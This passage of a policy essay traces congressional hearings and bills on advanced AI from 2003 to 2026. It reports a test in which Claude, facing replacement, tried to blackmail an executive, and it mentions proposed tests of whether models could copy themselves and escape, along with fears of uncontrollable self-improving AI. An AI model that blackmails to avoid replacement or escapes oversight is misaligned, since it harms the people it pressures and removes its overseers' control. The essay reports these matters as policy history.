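Bill Foster blamed a lack of technical advice. Congress had created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies for it. The office had about 140 full-time employees by 1995, when the new Republican majority stopped funding it in a drive to cut Congress's own costs. Its supporters thought its loss left members dependent on witnesses, agencies and lobbyists.

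The 2003 hearing supports Foster's view, because a permanent staff could have found out why the witnesses' estimates differed so much. In 2018, Lipinski had no adviser of his own who could tell him whether Brockman or Persons had the better evidence.

However, Persons was a technical adviser to Congress. His agency, the GAO, had taken over some of the old office's work, and it forecast "decades" without studying the question closely. A revived office might have done the same. Foster had the expertise, and he didn't ask about general AI either. More expertise would probably have improved the questions, but it would not have given anyone a reason to act on the answers.

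### Nobody asked for a law

The lack of organized pressure explains more of the cases than anything else. The 2015 open letter, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Cruz's witnesses in 2016 all called for more research, but none proposed a particular law, so even a senator who agreed with all of them would not have known what to put in a bill.

The computer industry opposed Sherman's proposal in 2004, and no group appears to have campaigned for it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, by contrast, had supporters outside Congress, and no industry stood to lose from it.

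The 2003 and 2020 clauses are exceptions, since both became law without any known campaign. Both were easy additions to bills that Congress wanted to pass for other reasons. A member could get a phrase about superhuman AI into a law without help, but would have needed allies to get an agency to act on it.

### Whether doing little was reasonable

Members who did nothing had a reasonable argument. Machines were still very limited in 2005, and in 2016 the White House had good reasons for thinking general AI was far off. Nobody knew which designs would succeed or how to control a very capable system. A law passed in 2018 might have relied on the FUTURE bill's flawed definition, or burdened useful research without making anyone safer.

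Slowness can also be a virtue. In 2023, Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said the Senate was created to "slow things down" and resist public sentiment. At a later hearing, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argued that loose rules on nuclear power had allowed an accident, which led to so much regulation that the country lost much of the benefit. His example supports sensible early rules, but it is also a reason to worry that a frightened legislature may overregulate.

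This defense is convincing for bans and licenses, since nobody could have said where the research ban that Sherman drafted in 2004 should stop. It is much less convincing for the smaller requests, because a study of the implications or a regular measurement of AI progress would have been useful whether general AI was ten years away or a hundred. Waiting for better evidence is sensible only if somebody is collecting it, and Congress did little to ensure that anyone was.

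In 2016, the White House thought human-level AI very unlikely before 2036, while Brockman's range for general AI began in 2026. In 2018, Persons said it would take decades, if it happened at all, and Brockman would not rule out 2023. By December 2026, AI systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Experts still disagreed about when general AI would arrive. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, gave "minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040,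 in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The early end of Brockman's range has held up far better than the White House's forecast. Persons could still be right, since 2040 is 22 years after he testified.

### What was different in May 2023

On May 16, 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery of IBM.

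The forecasts had not become much more alarming. Marcus said general AI was not that close and suggested 50 years, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Altman said it might take a long time and that he wasn't sure. Yet senators discussed licensing AI developers, which none of their predecessors had done after hearing similar estimates. This is strong evidence that distant forecasts had not been the main obstacle.

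The most obvious change was that senators had seen the technology work. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written and AI software had voiced in a clone of his own voice. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in her state and getting one that directed voters to an invented address.

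Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". He was right about public attention, but almost exactly a year earlier Horvitz had told other senators that large models were showing unexpected abilities and could write code on request. That information had not reached the voters or most of the Senate.

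This time, a company was also asking for rules. Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them. Brockman had asked Congress to measure progress, while his colleague Altman now wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licenses for the most capable systems. Altman also proposed outside audits and safety tests, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". These proposals gave senators something specific to support or oppose. Montgomery opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

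Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, also found a better way to ask. He told the witnesses to assume that someone in the AI community might use the technology, intentionally or not, "to kill all of us", then asked each of them for two or three reforms. His language was as lurid as anything about Skynet, but the assumption meant that no witness could reply that the danger was far off. When Montgomery recommended transparency and governance, Kennedy asked what she meant by transparency and who would do the governing. Altman gave his list of tests and audits in response to Kennedy's request for reforms.

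Senators also had the recent example of social media, which Blumenthal, Durbin, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina and Chris Coons of Delaware all said or implied Congress had handled badly. They had been in office during that failure, so it was a more persuasive example of the harm waiting could do than Sherman's comparison with the atomic bomb.

Other obstacles remained. The chairman, Blumenthal, and a witness, Altman, nearly turned a question about human survival into one about employment. Blumenthal read out an old remark in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that this was not Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world" and that this could happen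 in many ways, but he did not say what they were.

Senators also spent much of the time on more immediate concerns. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about songwriters' rights, and Klobuchar asked about elections and local newspapers. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, did discuss general AI after Altman explained that licenses were meant for future systems rather than existing ones. She agreed that it could do major harm but was unsure what kind of license would work.

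Congress also had not settled which committee was in charge. Alex Padilla was moving between this hearing and another on AI at the Homeland Security Committee, and Blackburn said the Commerce and Judiciary committees would have to decide how to proceed on privacy. Technical knowledge in Congress had not obviously improved either. Durbin doubted that Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise. Graham wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and joked that it should be easy to create one.

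The senators had a serious discussion but did not solve the problems of jurisdiction or expertise. The important changes were public attention and a specific request, but these were not enough to produce a law. Congress had still not created a licensing agency by December 2026.

### What still stood in the way in 2025

On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing at which general AI came up repeatedly. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* that he said showed a rogue AI army that had broken free of human control. He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He also said he was drafting a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people, according to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and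 Authoritarians* (2025).

This time, the conversation continued after science fiction came up, and the witnesses had real experiments to discuss. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, described a test in which its model Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. Neal Dunn, who had submitted muddled written questions about "psychopath" AIs seven years earlier, asked whether he should worry. Clark told him not to, because companies published such findings. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

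Congress could no longer justify inaction by saying that superhuman AI was far off. Clark expected systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. Beall, who now worked for an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, asked Congress to set up a classified program to measure the risk of losing control of AI. In 2018, no witness had come from such a group, and no member had heard such a specific request about control.

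Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the intelligence explosion. He said AI might soon do its own research and development, in ways people sometimes couldn't control, and asked how the United States could benefit from this while keeping China from doing the same. Clark replied that if a system occasionally attempts blackmail, nobody would want it to design its successor. Beall called automated research the red line where the danger starts. Moran agreed but repeated that the country had to win the race.

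The main obstacle was a perceived conflict between safety and speed. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most "AGI-serious" congressional discussion in history. But thezvi complained that most of the talk was about democracy, authoritarianism and winning. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said that safety and speed seemed to be competing values. Clark disagreed, and compared safety to the airbags and seat belts that help sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defense analyst, said too much attention to safety could absolutely slow the country down.

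Clark's comparison is only partly convincing. Buyers can value a seat belt because it protects them, but much of the harm from an uncontrolled AI system would fall on other people, so the market might not reward a company for preventing it. Competition with China did help in one way, by putting general AI on the agenda of a committee that had no other reason to discuss it.

The five-minute limit also still mattered. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked about agency budgets and who should pay for infrastructure before turning to superintelligence. She asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of its own systems, and whether this could create an independent AI that every country would have to deal with. Nobody had asked the witnesses this question in 2018. She had run out of time, so she asked for written answers, for which the printed transcript leaves a blank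 space.

Clark's advice on regulation also gave Congress a reason to wait, though it was more specific than the advice Cruz got in 2016. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses should require outside verification. Clark thought it was too early to decide and that the government and industry should design the tests first, ideally within a year.

### The standoff of 2026

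By 2026 members were asking blunter questions. At a House Oversight roundtable in April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min, who also took part. Robert Atkinson, whose think tank had sent a witness to the December 2017 hearing, said he did not think AI would kill people but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Cruz had heard much the same reassurance, along with a request for research money, ten years earlier. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible limits in place.

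There was now organized pressure. In September, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Sanders also proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Kennedy, who had asked for specific reforms in 2023, planned a bill requiring an AI "kill switch", but senators expected none of these measures to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

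The opposition was just as direct. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that companies could regulate themselves (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). President Trump called the issue a "hoax". An administration had helped defeat Sherman's small amendment in 2005, so it is unsurprising that a president's opposition could hold up much larger bills.

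Jurisdiction mattered more than it had in 2018 because members now had large bills to refer to committees. Hawley and Blumenthal had worked together on the Judiciary Committee, and their bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. It went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, favored light regulation (Roll Call, *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*). In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In November, a senator proposed a select committee on AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

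The departures of 2019 explain little, because other interested members stayed and gained power but did not agree on what to do. Cruz, who had twice asked about Skynet, now chaired the committee with the most influence over Congress's response. He was negotiating an AI safety bill with Klobuchar, but the talks had stalled by late September, and he told Everett and Gold (2026) that he was frustrated (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and a sponsor of the 2017 bill that defined general AI, presented her own plan for "catastrophic" AI risks that fall, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

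More immediate concerns still had an advantage. The only AI measure that Congress could plausibly have passed before the November elections concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described it as relatively toothless. Voters see their electricity bills every month, but they would find it hard to notice the benefit of a law that prevented loss of control over AI.

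At the start of December, members had three detailed bills on advanced AI to consider. One was the SAFE AI Act, a House draft from two Democrats and a Republican. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how quickly companies increase their systems' abilities and require them to keep people in charge of AI research. The same piece called it the first bill to tackle self-improving AI directly, nine years after Cruz quoted Hawking on the subject. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, and it had only one Republican supporter. The sitting Congress also had only about a month left, so the sponsors would almost certainly have to start again in January.
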